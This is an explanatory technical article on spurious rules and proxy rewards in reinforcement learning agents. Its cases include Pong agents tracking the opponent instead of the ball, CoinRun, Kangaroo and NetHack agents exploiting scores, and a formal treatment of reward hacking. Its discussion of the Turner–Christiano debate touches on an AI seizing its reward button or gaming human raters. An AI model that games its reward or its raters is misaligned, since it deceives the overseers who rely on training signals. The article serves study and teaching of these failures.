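# Spurious learned rules and proxy rewards in reinforcement learning agents

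## Reward, policy and training distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. An agent can score well for the wrong reason. In the Atari video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the opponent's paddle follows the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found agents that had learned to place their own paddle based on the opponent's position. When the researchers hid the opponent, these agents played no better than agents that press buttons at random.

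Those agents genuinely earned every point they won in training, but the rule they had learned was wrong. Training can reward a wrong rule as well as a right one.

### States, actions and returns

An agent acts step by step in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which in Pong consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. The agent receives an observation, which may contain only part of the state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, which is one reason Atari agents usually receive the last few frames together (four, in the Pong experiments). The agent then takes an action, such as moving up or down. The environment changes to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number.

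The policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. In symbols, it is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In modern work, a neural network computes this probability, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

Rewards often come late, so what counts is their sum over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from step $t$ as

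$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it lies fifteen steps away and 0.84 at seventeen, so an agent gains a little by being quick. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the return that an agent following policy $\pi$ can expect on average from state $s$. A close relative, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

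One quantity sums up how good a policy is. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole record of one episode, with its states, actions and rewards. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of that trajectory and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the policy produces it, the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole survey of training methods on this formula because it has only two terms: how likely each course of events is under the policy, and how much reward it earns. The formula has no term for why the policy chose an action.

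### How training changes a policy

The simplest method follows the slope of $J$ uphill. The slope works out as an average, written $\mathbb{E}$, over the trajectories that the policy produces:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

After the agent plays, the update shifts the parameters to make each action it took more probable in the same state, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. The agent needs no model of the environment for this, because the terms that describe the environment do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient.

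As it stands the method is crude, because it credits every action with the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. A better weight is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. Say an agent wins 60 per cent of rallies from a certain position, and 80 per cent when it starts by moving up. With a reward of 1 for a won rally and no discounting, the position has a value of 0.6 and moving up has an advantage of 0.2, so training makes moving up more likely there. An action with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

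Computing advantages requires an estimate of value, so actor-critic methods train a second function, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates $V$. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate for the previous state with the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next state. If the second quantity is larger, the step went better than estimated, and the algorithm raises the actor's probability of taking that action.

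Training adjusts the policy based only on states the agent has visited. But the network uses the same parameters in every state, so each adjustment also changes what the policy would do in states the agent has never visited, and training has not tested those changes against the reward.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

Algorithms differ in which policy generates the data they learn from. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trained the main Pong agents above, is on-policy, meaning it learns from data generated by the current policy. It collects a batch of trajectories, computes advantages and makes several passes over the batch. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its value when the batch was collected. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

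Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's distribution over next tokens. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *SPS* (2026) counts among the most widely used algorithms for training language models on checkable tasks, keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each, and sets the advantage of response $i$ to

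$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take four answers to a mathematics problem, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in a response receives the same figure. A muddled step that happened to precede a right answer therefore gets as much encouragement as a sound one. And if all four answers are right, the rewards give no push in any direction, however poor the reasoning in some of them.

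GRPO is designed to be on-policy, but large training runs are often not strictly so. According to *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026), the model being updated can drift far from the version that generated the responses.

DQN (Deep Q-Network) is an off-policy algorithm. It trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and picks the action with the highest estimate, with some random actions mixed in for exploration. It stores every step the agent takes in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The training data therefore come from many earlier versions of the agent, including poorly trained ones that visited states the finished agent never reaches. A larger buffer preserves more of this variety. Buffers usually work as queues, so a small one soon holds only data from a few recent and very similar policies, as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point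 out in *Bad Habits*.

### What a network may ignore

In a simple enough problem, an algorithm can keep a table with a separate entry for every state, but Pong has far too many possible screens for that. A neural network instead treats many states alike, ignoring some of the differences between them. According to Suau and colleagues, the network learns to ignore any variable it does not need for estimating values or choosing the best action. This is usually helpful, because a Pong agent that had to learn afresh for every change in the displayed score would make little progress.

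However, training can only establish what is unnecessary on the data it supplies. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. The designers set part of this distribution when they choose the game, the levels and the starting positions. The agent's behaviour determines the rest, which is why $p_\theta(\tau)$ in the formula for expected return has the subscript $\theta$.

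A distribution shift occurs when the agent later faces a different mix of situations. Usually someone has changed the environment or used the agent for something new, but the agent's own behavior can also cause the shift. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to chop trees in a small grid world where trees grow back more slowly the fewer of them remain. While the agent was clumsy, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became competent, it cleared the forest in most runs and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

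### Why reward does not settle the rule

A cue is any feature of the situation that the policy's choices may depend on. In Pong, the ball's height is one cue and the opponent's height is another. The designers' intended rule is to move toward the ball. Moving toward the opponent is a spurious rule, which earns reward in training only because the opponent's height correlates with the ball's. The table compares the two rules in a simplified Pong that gives a reward of 1 for meeting the ball and 0 for missing it.

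| Situation | Follow the ball | Reward | Follow the opponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: ball high, opponent high | up | 1 | up | 1 |
| Training: ball low, opponent low | down | 1 | down | 1 |
| After a shift: ball high, opponent low | up | 1 | down | 0 |
| After a shift: ball low, opponent high | down | 1 | up | 0 |

The last two rows are distinguishing situations, in which the two rules give different actions. Without such situations in training, reward does not distinguish the rules. Two policies that choose the same actions in every situation that arises in training produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so they have the same $J$ for any reward function. Playing more games of the same kind or doubling the reward does not change this.

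The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on the training distribution. Testing on held-out data from that distribution does not show how these predictors differ.

Real training rarely gives the perfect overlap shown in the table. In Pong the opponent trails the ball by a small delay, and Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of over 99 per cent between the two heights, so the rules occasionally call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that such rare differences may do little to rule out the wrong goal. Its example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always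 in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" usually lead to the same place. Suppose that returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training could stop at a policy that heads for the corner in every maze. This is because a policy that is perfect in all the other mazes can fail completely in the distinguishing ones and lose no more than their share of the average return. If the cheese is out of place in one maze in a hundred, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

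The theorem proves that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it. According to Shah and colleagues, the policy that training finds depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning toward some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the network's starting parameters.

A common view is that agents lean towards whatever is easiest to learn. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) measures a feature's difficulty by the fewest examples a network needs to learn it to a given accuracy. Its model plausibly assumes that shortcuts, meaning easy cues used in place of the feature that matters, need fewer examples than real chains of reasoning. Pong offers modest support. The ball flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may have been more reliable to track.

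*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) gives a more careful account for networks that learn from labelled examples. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, made up of a rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. With few examples, the shortest description is a simple shortcut plus a handful of exceptions. As examples accumulate, so do the exceptions, and eventually a more complex rule gives a shorter description. Neural networks on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order this account predicts. On this account, more data helps only if it contains exceptions to the shortcut, and the first two rows of the table contain none. In some of the paper's cases, a smaller dataset protected the network from an unreliable cue because that cue was more complex than the reliable one.

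### Where spurious rules come from

The reward itself may be faulty. A true reward would score exactly what designers want, but they train agents on a proxy reward, which can diverge from it. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Here the two rules earn different rewards and the wrong one earns more, so further training on the same signal entrenches it. Scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward is called reward hacking.

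An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if its training data are too narrow. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as a separate problem from a badly specified reward. When several goals fit the training situations equally well, the agent may pursue an unintended one. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to that end rather than to the coin. Rewriting the reward does not fix this problem, because the reward was already correct.

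The remaining source is the agent's own behaviour, which becomes less varied as its policy settles. An agent that always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one can forget the signal, because its position now carries the same information. If it is then pushed onto the other path, it heads for the wrong goal. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The agent's behaviour creates the correlation between position and colour, so a designer who checked the training levels beforehand would not have found it.

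## Fitting a rule, relying on a cue and representing a rule

The statement that a Pong agent "follows the opponent" can mean three things. It may mean only that the agent's paddle goes where the opponent's paddle goes. It may mean that the opponent's position causes the agent's moves, so that a different position would have produced a different move. Or it may mean that the network represents the opponent's position, or even the rule of staying level with it, and uses that representation to choose its moves. Each claim needs its own evidence, and watching ordinary games supports only the first.

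### Fitting and guiding

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammars. The grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule fits speech if it correctly describes it, and guides speech if it is a cause of it. His standard for guiding was strict, since the speaker must know the rule and be able to state it.

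A policy $\pi$ that picks one action in each situation fits a rule $f$ on a set of situations $D$ if $\pi(s) = f(s)$ for every $s$ in $D$. If $D$ contains only games in which the opponent stays level with the ball, a good Pong agent fits "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent" equally well. A policy can fit a rule whatever mechanism produces its actions, just as falling stones, in Quine's example, fit the law of falling bodies.

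The psychologist B. F. Skinner drew a related distinction in *An operant analysis of problem solving* (Skinner, 1984), a reprint of a 1966 essay. Behaviour is contingency-shaped if its consequences built it up directly, and rule-governed if it follows a statement of what leads to what. A baseball outfielder runs to where a fly ball will land because past catches and misses shaped that behaviour, while a ship's commander uses calculations to steer to where a returning satellite will come down. Skinner held that the two kinds of behaviour are never exactly alike, because different variables control them. In a passage from chapter 6 of *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he added that people who have received instructions may behave like people who learned by trial, yet change differently under another influence, such as a drug.

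A Pong agent resembles the outfielder. Rewards shaped its policy, and nobody gave it a rule in words, so by Quine's strict standard no rule guides it. The term "spurious rule" therefore describes what the agent's actions depend on, which is a weaker claim than that a rule guides the agent but a stronger one than that its behavior fits a rule.

### Reliance as the result of an intervention

An experimenter can test for dependence by changing the cue, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the action changes. Split the observation into the cue $c$ and the rest, $x$. The policy relies on the cue in that situation if there is another value $c'$ for which

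$$\pi(a \mid c', x) \neq \pi(a \mid c, x)$$

for some action $a$. Both sides of the comparison concern the same policy with the same $x$, so it does not matter how often $c$ and $x$ went together in training.

Reliance also comes in degrees. One simple measure is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid c', x) - \pi(a \mid c, x)\big|,$$

which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). Suppose an agent moves up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 when the opponent is high. With the opponent low and the rest of the screen unchanged, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Then $\Delta = 0.7$. An experimenter would average this over many situations, because a policy may depend on a cue in some of them and not in others.

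Representing a rule requires more than relying on a cue. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the network uses as information about that thing to produce behaviour. If the opponent's height affects the agent's moves, information about that height must pass through the network. But the network need not contain any state that stands for the rule "stay level with the opponent". The rule may exist only in how the weights connect inputs to outputs. A network may also carry information about the ball that never affects its behaviour.

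### Pong with the opponent hidden or held still

Delfosse and colleagues measured how closely the Atari opponent follows the ball by letting a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recording the heights of both the opponent and the ball every ten frames. The linear (Pearson) correlation between the two heights was 99.6 per cent.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent on the ordinary game. The deep agents were convolutional networks that read the screen. The others, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and choose an action with a decision tree that a person can read. On average, the deep agents won by 16.4 points and the SCoBots by 17.2, while a human player won by 14.6 and random play lost by 20.7. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human 100, the deep agents scored about 105.

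The problem first showed up in the decision tree. A SCoBot was choosing its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and seemed largely to ignore the ball. The researchers then tested agents on modified versions of the game from HackAtari, a collection of Atari variants. Both kinds of agent collapsed to random play in a version where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and agents trained with DQN suffered similar drops. In another version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball.

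Making the opponent invisible leaves the physics of the game unchanged, but it produces screens that never occurred in training, and a network may fail on unfamiliar screens whatever it relied on before. Freezing the opponent avoids this problem because a paddle at any given height is familiar. It also breaks the correlation at the right moment, while the ball is travelling toward the agent. Delfosse and colleagues cite their results on both versions as evidence against importance maps, which had marked the ball and both paddles as relevant.

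In a further experiment, the agents did not need the opponent. When the researchers removed it from the SCoBots' list of objects, along with some other features they judged unnecessary, the new agents finished 17.5 points ahead and could also play the invisible-opponent version. They scored 0.3 points more than the original SCoBots, a difference well within the spread between runs. So the spurious rule had not improved the score, and the reward neither favored nor discouraged it. Agents that received an extra reward for staying close to the ball also mastered the game without relying on the opponent.

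Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, had already reported much of the problem that Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. They wrote their own version of Pong and trained small networks against two programmed opponents. One always tracked the ball, as the Atari opponent does. The other tracked it only as it approached and moved up or down at random after returning it. Against the constant tracker, agents often reached the winning score of 21 after about 6,000 training iterations. Against the partial tracker, the same kind of agent never scored above 15 in 10,000 iterations. Agents that had learned to beat the constant tracker did no better than random play against the partial tracker or a human.

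Neuwirth and Riley suggest that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position. The ball was only 2 pixels wide, and after the researchers enlarged it to 6 pixels, an agent learned to play well enough to compete with a human. This supports their explanation, because an agent has less need for the paddle as a cue when the ball is easier to see.

Their evidence is less direct than that from the invisible opponent, because a new opponent changes more than the cue: it also creates new positions and shots. The human games are also harder to interpret because the network's input was the difference between successive frames, in which a motionless paddle does not appear, and human players sometimes keep still. The failure against the partial tracker is better evidence, since that paddle was always moving.

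### Where the definition comes under strain

Suppose the opponent in some version of Pong always stayed exactly level with the ball. An agent that followed the opponent would then never lose a point by doing so. It would still rely on the opponent by the definition above, because an experimenter can edit the screen so that the two heights differ. This seems right, because the agent has a weakness that a new opponent would expose at once, even though ordinary play cannot. The drawback is that the test must use screens unlike any in training, on which the network may behave erratically. The definition cannot distinguish two features only when no edit could separate them, as with the ball's height in pixels and its height in centimetres, which are the same cue under two names.

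Another difficulty is that the opponent moves in response to the ball. If an experimenter moves the ball and lets the opponent respond, an agent that looks only at the opponent will also move, and will appear to be tracking the ball. The experimenter can rule this out by holding the opponent in place. The table lists heights in pixels for three simple policies. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it hits the ball if the paddle's centre is within 8 pixels of the ball's height.

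| Ball | Opponent | Follow the ball | Follow the opponent | Aim halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 100, hit | 98, hit | 99, hit |
| 60 | 58 | 60, hit | 58, hit | 59, hit |
| 60 | 98 | 60, hit | 98, miss | 79, miss |
| 100 | 60 | 100, hit | 60, miss | 80, miss |

The ball moves between the top two rows and the opponent follows it, so all three policies look equally sound. The policies behave differently only when one object moves without the other.

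Not every effect of the right feature is a spurious cue, though. The bright pixels that show the ball are also an effect of the ball's position in the game's memory, and an agent that learns from the screen has only pixels to learn from. The opponent's paddle is a poor guide because its link to the ball depends on how the opponent plays, which changes with the opponent, whereas the pixels show the ball's position whoever is playing. An intervention can therefore establish that a policy relies on a cue, but whether that reliance is spurious depends on which changes the designers expect the agent to cope with.

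The halfway policy in the table relies on both the ball and the opponent, and may be closer to what Neuwirth and Riley's agents had learned. For such a policy, it is better to measure how much each object affects the action than to ask which one the policy uses. The halfway policy also shows a limit of the invisible-opponent experiment. If a missing opponent enters the calculation as a height of zero and the ball is at 100, the policy aims at 50 and misses badly, even though it gives the ball half the weight. A collapse to random play therefore shows that the agents needed to see the opponent, but not that they ignored the ball. Testing whether they ignored it would require moving the ball while the opponent stayed put.

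Changing one cue at a time can also fail to show that a policy relies on either cue. For example, a policy might move its paddle up whenever the ball or the opponent is above it. When both are above the paddle, lowering only one makes no difference, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the policy uses neither. Lowering both together reveals the dependence.

### Whether dispositions are enough

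These tests all concern what a policy would do in various situations. On one view, having a rule is just a matter of such behavior, so two networks that would take the same action on every possible input follow the same rule, even if their internal structure differs. On the other view, internal structure also matters.

Quine gives the best argument that dispositions are enough. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, even when another would generate the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could decide between the grammars. He argued that the claim makes sense only if it is connected to how speakers are disposed to behave in observable circumstances, for example which transformations of a sentence they will accept. Asking a speaker whether the true parts of "ABC" are "AB" and "C" or "A" and "BC" does not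 help, because the person asking does not yet know what would make an answer correct.

Dispositions include more than past behaviour. Sugar that never gets wet is still soluble, and an agent that follows the opponent has different dispositions from one that follows the ball, even if the two have behaved the same in every game so far. So on this view, an agent can fit the training games without having the right rule.

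The practical problem with this view is that nobody can test every disposition. There are far too many possible screens, and many rules will fit any finite set of tests, just as many fit the training games. Those who care about internal structure reply that knowing the mechanism lets researchers predict behavior in cases nobody has tried. For example, the SCoBot's decision tree indicated that the agent's decisions depended on its distance from the opponent before the researchers had made the opponent invisible. The resulting prediction held even for the deep agents, which have no readable tree.

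*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) found a looser connection between internal states and robustness. The researchers trained one Pong agent against the built-in opponent and two others against earlier versions of themselves. The standard agent perfected a shot that the built-in opponent could not return, but a new opponent trained against it learned to beat it within about a million steps. The self-play agents were harder to beat. The researchers then used a linear probe, a simple regression on a network's internal activations, to predict the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side. The probe explained 55 and 57 per cent of the variance for the two self-play agents, but only 41 per cent for the standard agent, which had also been the easiest to beat.

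The results from these three agents give modest support. The probe also measures what information the activations contain but does not test whether the agent uses it. In ordinary play, the opponent's paddle also provides information about the ball, so part of the standard agent's 41 per cent could come from activations that track the paddle.

A defender of dispositions can accept all of this and still value internal structure as evidence about what a policy would do. On that account, the decision tree became credible because the invisible-opponent test confirmed it, and the importance maps lost credibility because the test contradicted them. The two sides can still disagree about whether changes to the machinery count as circumstances too. Skinner's drug changes the machinery, and so does further training of a neural network. Two networks with identical outputs can diverge after identical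 further training, because each update depends on the parameters that produced the outputs. The two views are nearly the same if responses to training count as dispositions, but if only responses to observations count, internal structure determines something that dispositions do not. For a policy that will not learn any more, the dispositional view seems right about what designers need to know, and the other view is right that they will seldom find it out through behavioural tests alone.

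### Obtaining reward without representing it

A policy that earns high reward throughout training fits the rule "do whatever earns reward". Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such a policy does not necessarily pursue reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In ordinary training, reward and task completion go together, so training does not show whether an agent meets that definition.

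The argument rests on how training uses reward. In the policy gradient, the return determines how strongly an update reinforces an action and has no further role. The policy takes the state as input, and the state need not contain the reward. For example, a policy can return the ball by subtracting its paddle's height from the ball's height and moving accordingly, without representing points at all. Actor-critic methods also train a critic to estimate returns, but the actor can choose its moves without using those estimates.

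Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward an AI system each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens whatever led the system to bin rubbish, such as a tendency to grab litter that comes into view. Even if the system later models the fact that the button causes these updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because nothing in its training so far has strengthened choices made for the sake of the button. Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents with high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner therefore treats reward as just one of the cues the policy might track.

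In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO. Even for these methods, researchers disagree about what capable systems will learn to pursue. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour it. The two would earn the same only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes replied that after a few early successes an agent might come to favour the task, the reward or both, and that no real agent explores everything. Lukas Finnveden answered that small mismatches between reward and task completion are always present in some settings, such as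 when human raters supply the reward, and that an agent could then almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will score highly.

Christiano's objection is strongest where such mismatches are frequent, because they distinguish policies that pursue reward from those that don't, and favour the former. But the objection concerns what training will eventually produce in very capable systems, so it doesn't refute the more basic point that a policy can obtain reward reliably without representing it.

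### What success across many goals implies

An agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals has less freedom in how it represents its environment than in how it represents reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment behaves.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as part of its input and acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability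 of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable, so $\delta$ is a ceiling on its relative failure rate. Let $p$ be the probability that a given action in one state leads to some other given state. Then the policy alone determines an estimate of $p$ whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a lever might open a door 35 per cent of the time. The agent can step left and try to have the door open at most $k$ times in twenty pulls, or step right and try to have it open more than $k$ times. Its first step shows which outcome is more likely. The probability of at most six openings is 0.42 and that of at most seven is 0.60, so a perfect agent goes right for $k = 6$ and left for $k = 7$. An experimenter who sees the agent switch from right to left at $k = 7$ can estimate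 the door's probability of opening as 7/20, or 0.35.

The bound tightens slowly with depth. For a transition with probability 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 0.105 at depth 51 and half that at depth 201. For a transition with probability 0.01, it is 0.021 at depth 51, about twice the probability. A competent agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare events. But the method can also work when the assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

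The result does not cover every successful agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals concerning only its next step even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent lacks the required competence across the goals, its policy may fit a model that differs from the true environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the method depends on giving the agent different goals. The Pong agents have only one goal and no input for another, so the theorem does not apply to them, and their reliance on the opponent does not contradict it.

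Where the theorem applies, it supports the view that dispositions are enough for representation, since behaviour across many goals determines what information the policy contains. It does not show that the agent represents the environment in the sense that requires the agent to use that information. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

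*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this gap easier to see. It extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. For the goals in that proof, an optimal agent only has to judge which of two events is more likely, choose its first action accordingly, and then move at random. Cifuentes also notes that if the goals concerned observations rather than hidden states, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations themselves, assuming the environment can return to an earlier situation for repeated tests.

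Even an accurate transition model may leave out the most important causal fact in Pong, which is that the ball influences the opponent. If one part of the state affects another at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually fit influence in either direction, so an agent could succeed at every goal without knowing which direction is correct. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which relaxes the theorem to cover average performance and randomised policies, finds the same limit. The real Pong opponent reacts with a delay, so a transition model would include some of the ball's influence on it, but that influence comes from one opponent's program.

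A new opponent is a change in the environment, which a separate theorem covers. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs close to optimally across a large set of distribution shifts. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could therefore master every goal in standard Pong and still fail when the opponent stops following the ball.

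## Proxy rewards and the behaviour they reinforce

A proxy reward is the part of the training set-up that stands in for the true reward, and designers can write it down before training begins. A proxy goal is a property of the trained policy, and researchers infer this goal from what the policy does in new situations. Either can occur without the other. The CoinRun agents were trained on the correct reward but learned a proxy goal, reaching the end of the level. An agent trained on points in Kangaroo has a proxy reward even if it always climbs to the joey.

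### Why designers use proxies

The true reward in chess is easy to state. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) ignores draws and assigns a reward of 1 to winning positions, −1 to losing positions and 0 to all others. Protecting the queen earns no reward, because a player values the queen only as a means of winning.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, notes that the true goal is often achieved too rarely to train on or is too hard to specify, as with a suitably polite tone in conversation. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from, because if every return is zero, every policy-gradient update is zero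 too. Designers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly.

Designers also use proxy rewards because having people judge an agent's behaviour at every step would take too much work. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents from judgements about which of two short clips of play was better. Even their fullest schedule of 6,800 judgements covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's 50 million steps. A model fitted to those judgements supplied the reward for the other steps.

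### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal test for whether a proxy could lead an agent astray. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

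The proxy and true rewards rank some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, in opposite orders. Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would raise the proxy reward, and so look like progress in training, but would make the behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The table gives the returns of three policies under the true reward and two incomplete proxies.

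| Policy | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preferences, although it ties the second and third policies when the owner prefers one to the other. This remains true if the robot can choose any combination of rooms.

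A small change in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy unsafe. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy counts clean rooms. The proxy then never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom (3 against 2.5), but the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other pair.

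The two-room proxy is also no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans all three rooms on one day in ten and only the attic on the other nine. Its average true reward is 1.2 and its average proxy reward is 1.1. A second robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen every day gets a true reward of 2 but a proxy reward of 1, so it scores lower than the first robot on the proxy despite earning more true reward.

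### Why so few proxies are safe

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. This result applies when the policy set includes all stochastic policies. A hackable proxy reverses the true reward's ranking of at least one pair of policies. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it cannot reverse a ranking, but it also gives the agent nothing to learn from. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

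The proof treats policies as points in space. Let the visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times that policy $\pi$ can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum of visit counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Its return is the sum of those counts, weighted by the reward function. Because this sum is linear, all points with the same true return lie on one flat surface, and all points with the same proxy return lie on another.

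Now take a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Small changes to these probabilities can move the policy's point slightly in any direction that visit counts allow. If the two flat surfaces through the point differ, they divide the space around it into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy return is higher than at the point while the true return is lower. Some policy lies in that wedge, so the reward pair is hackable.

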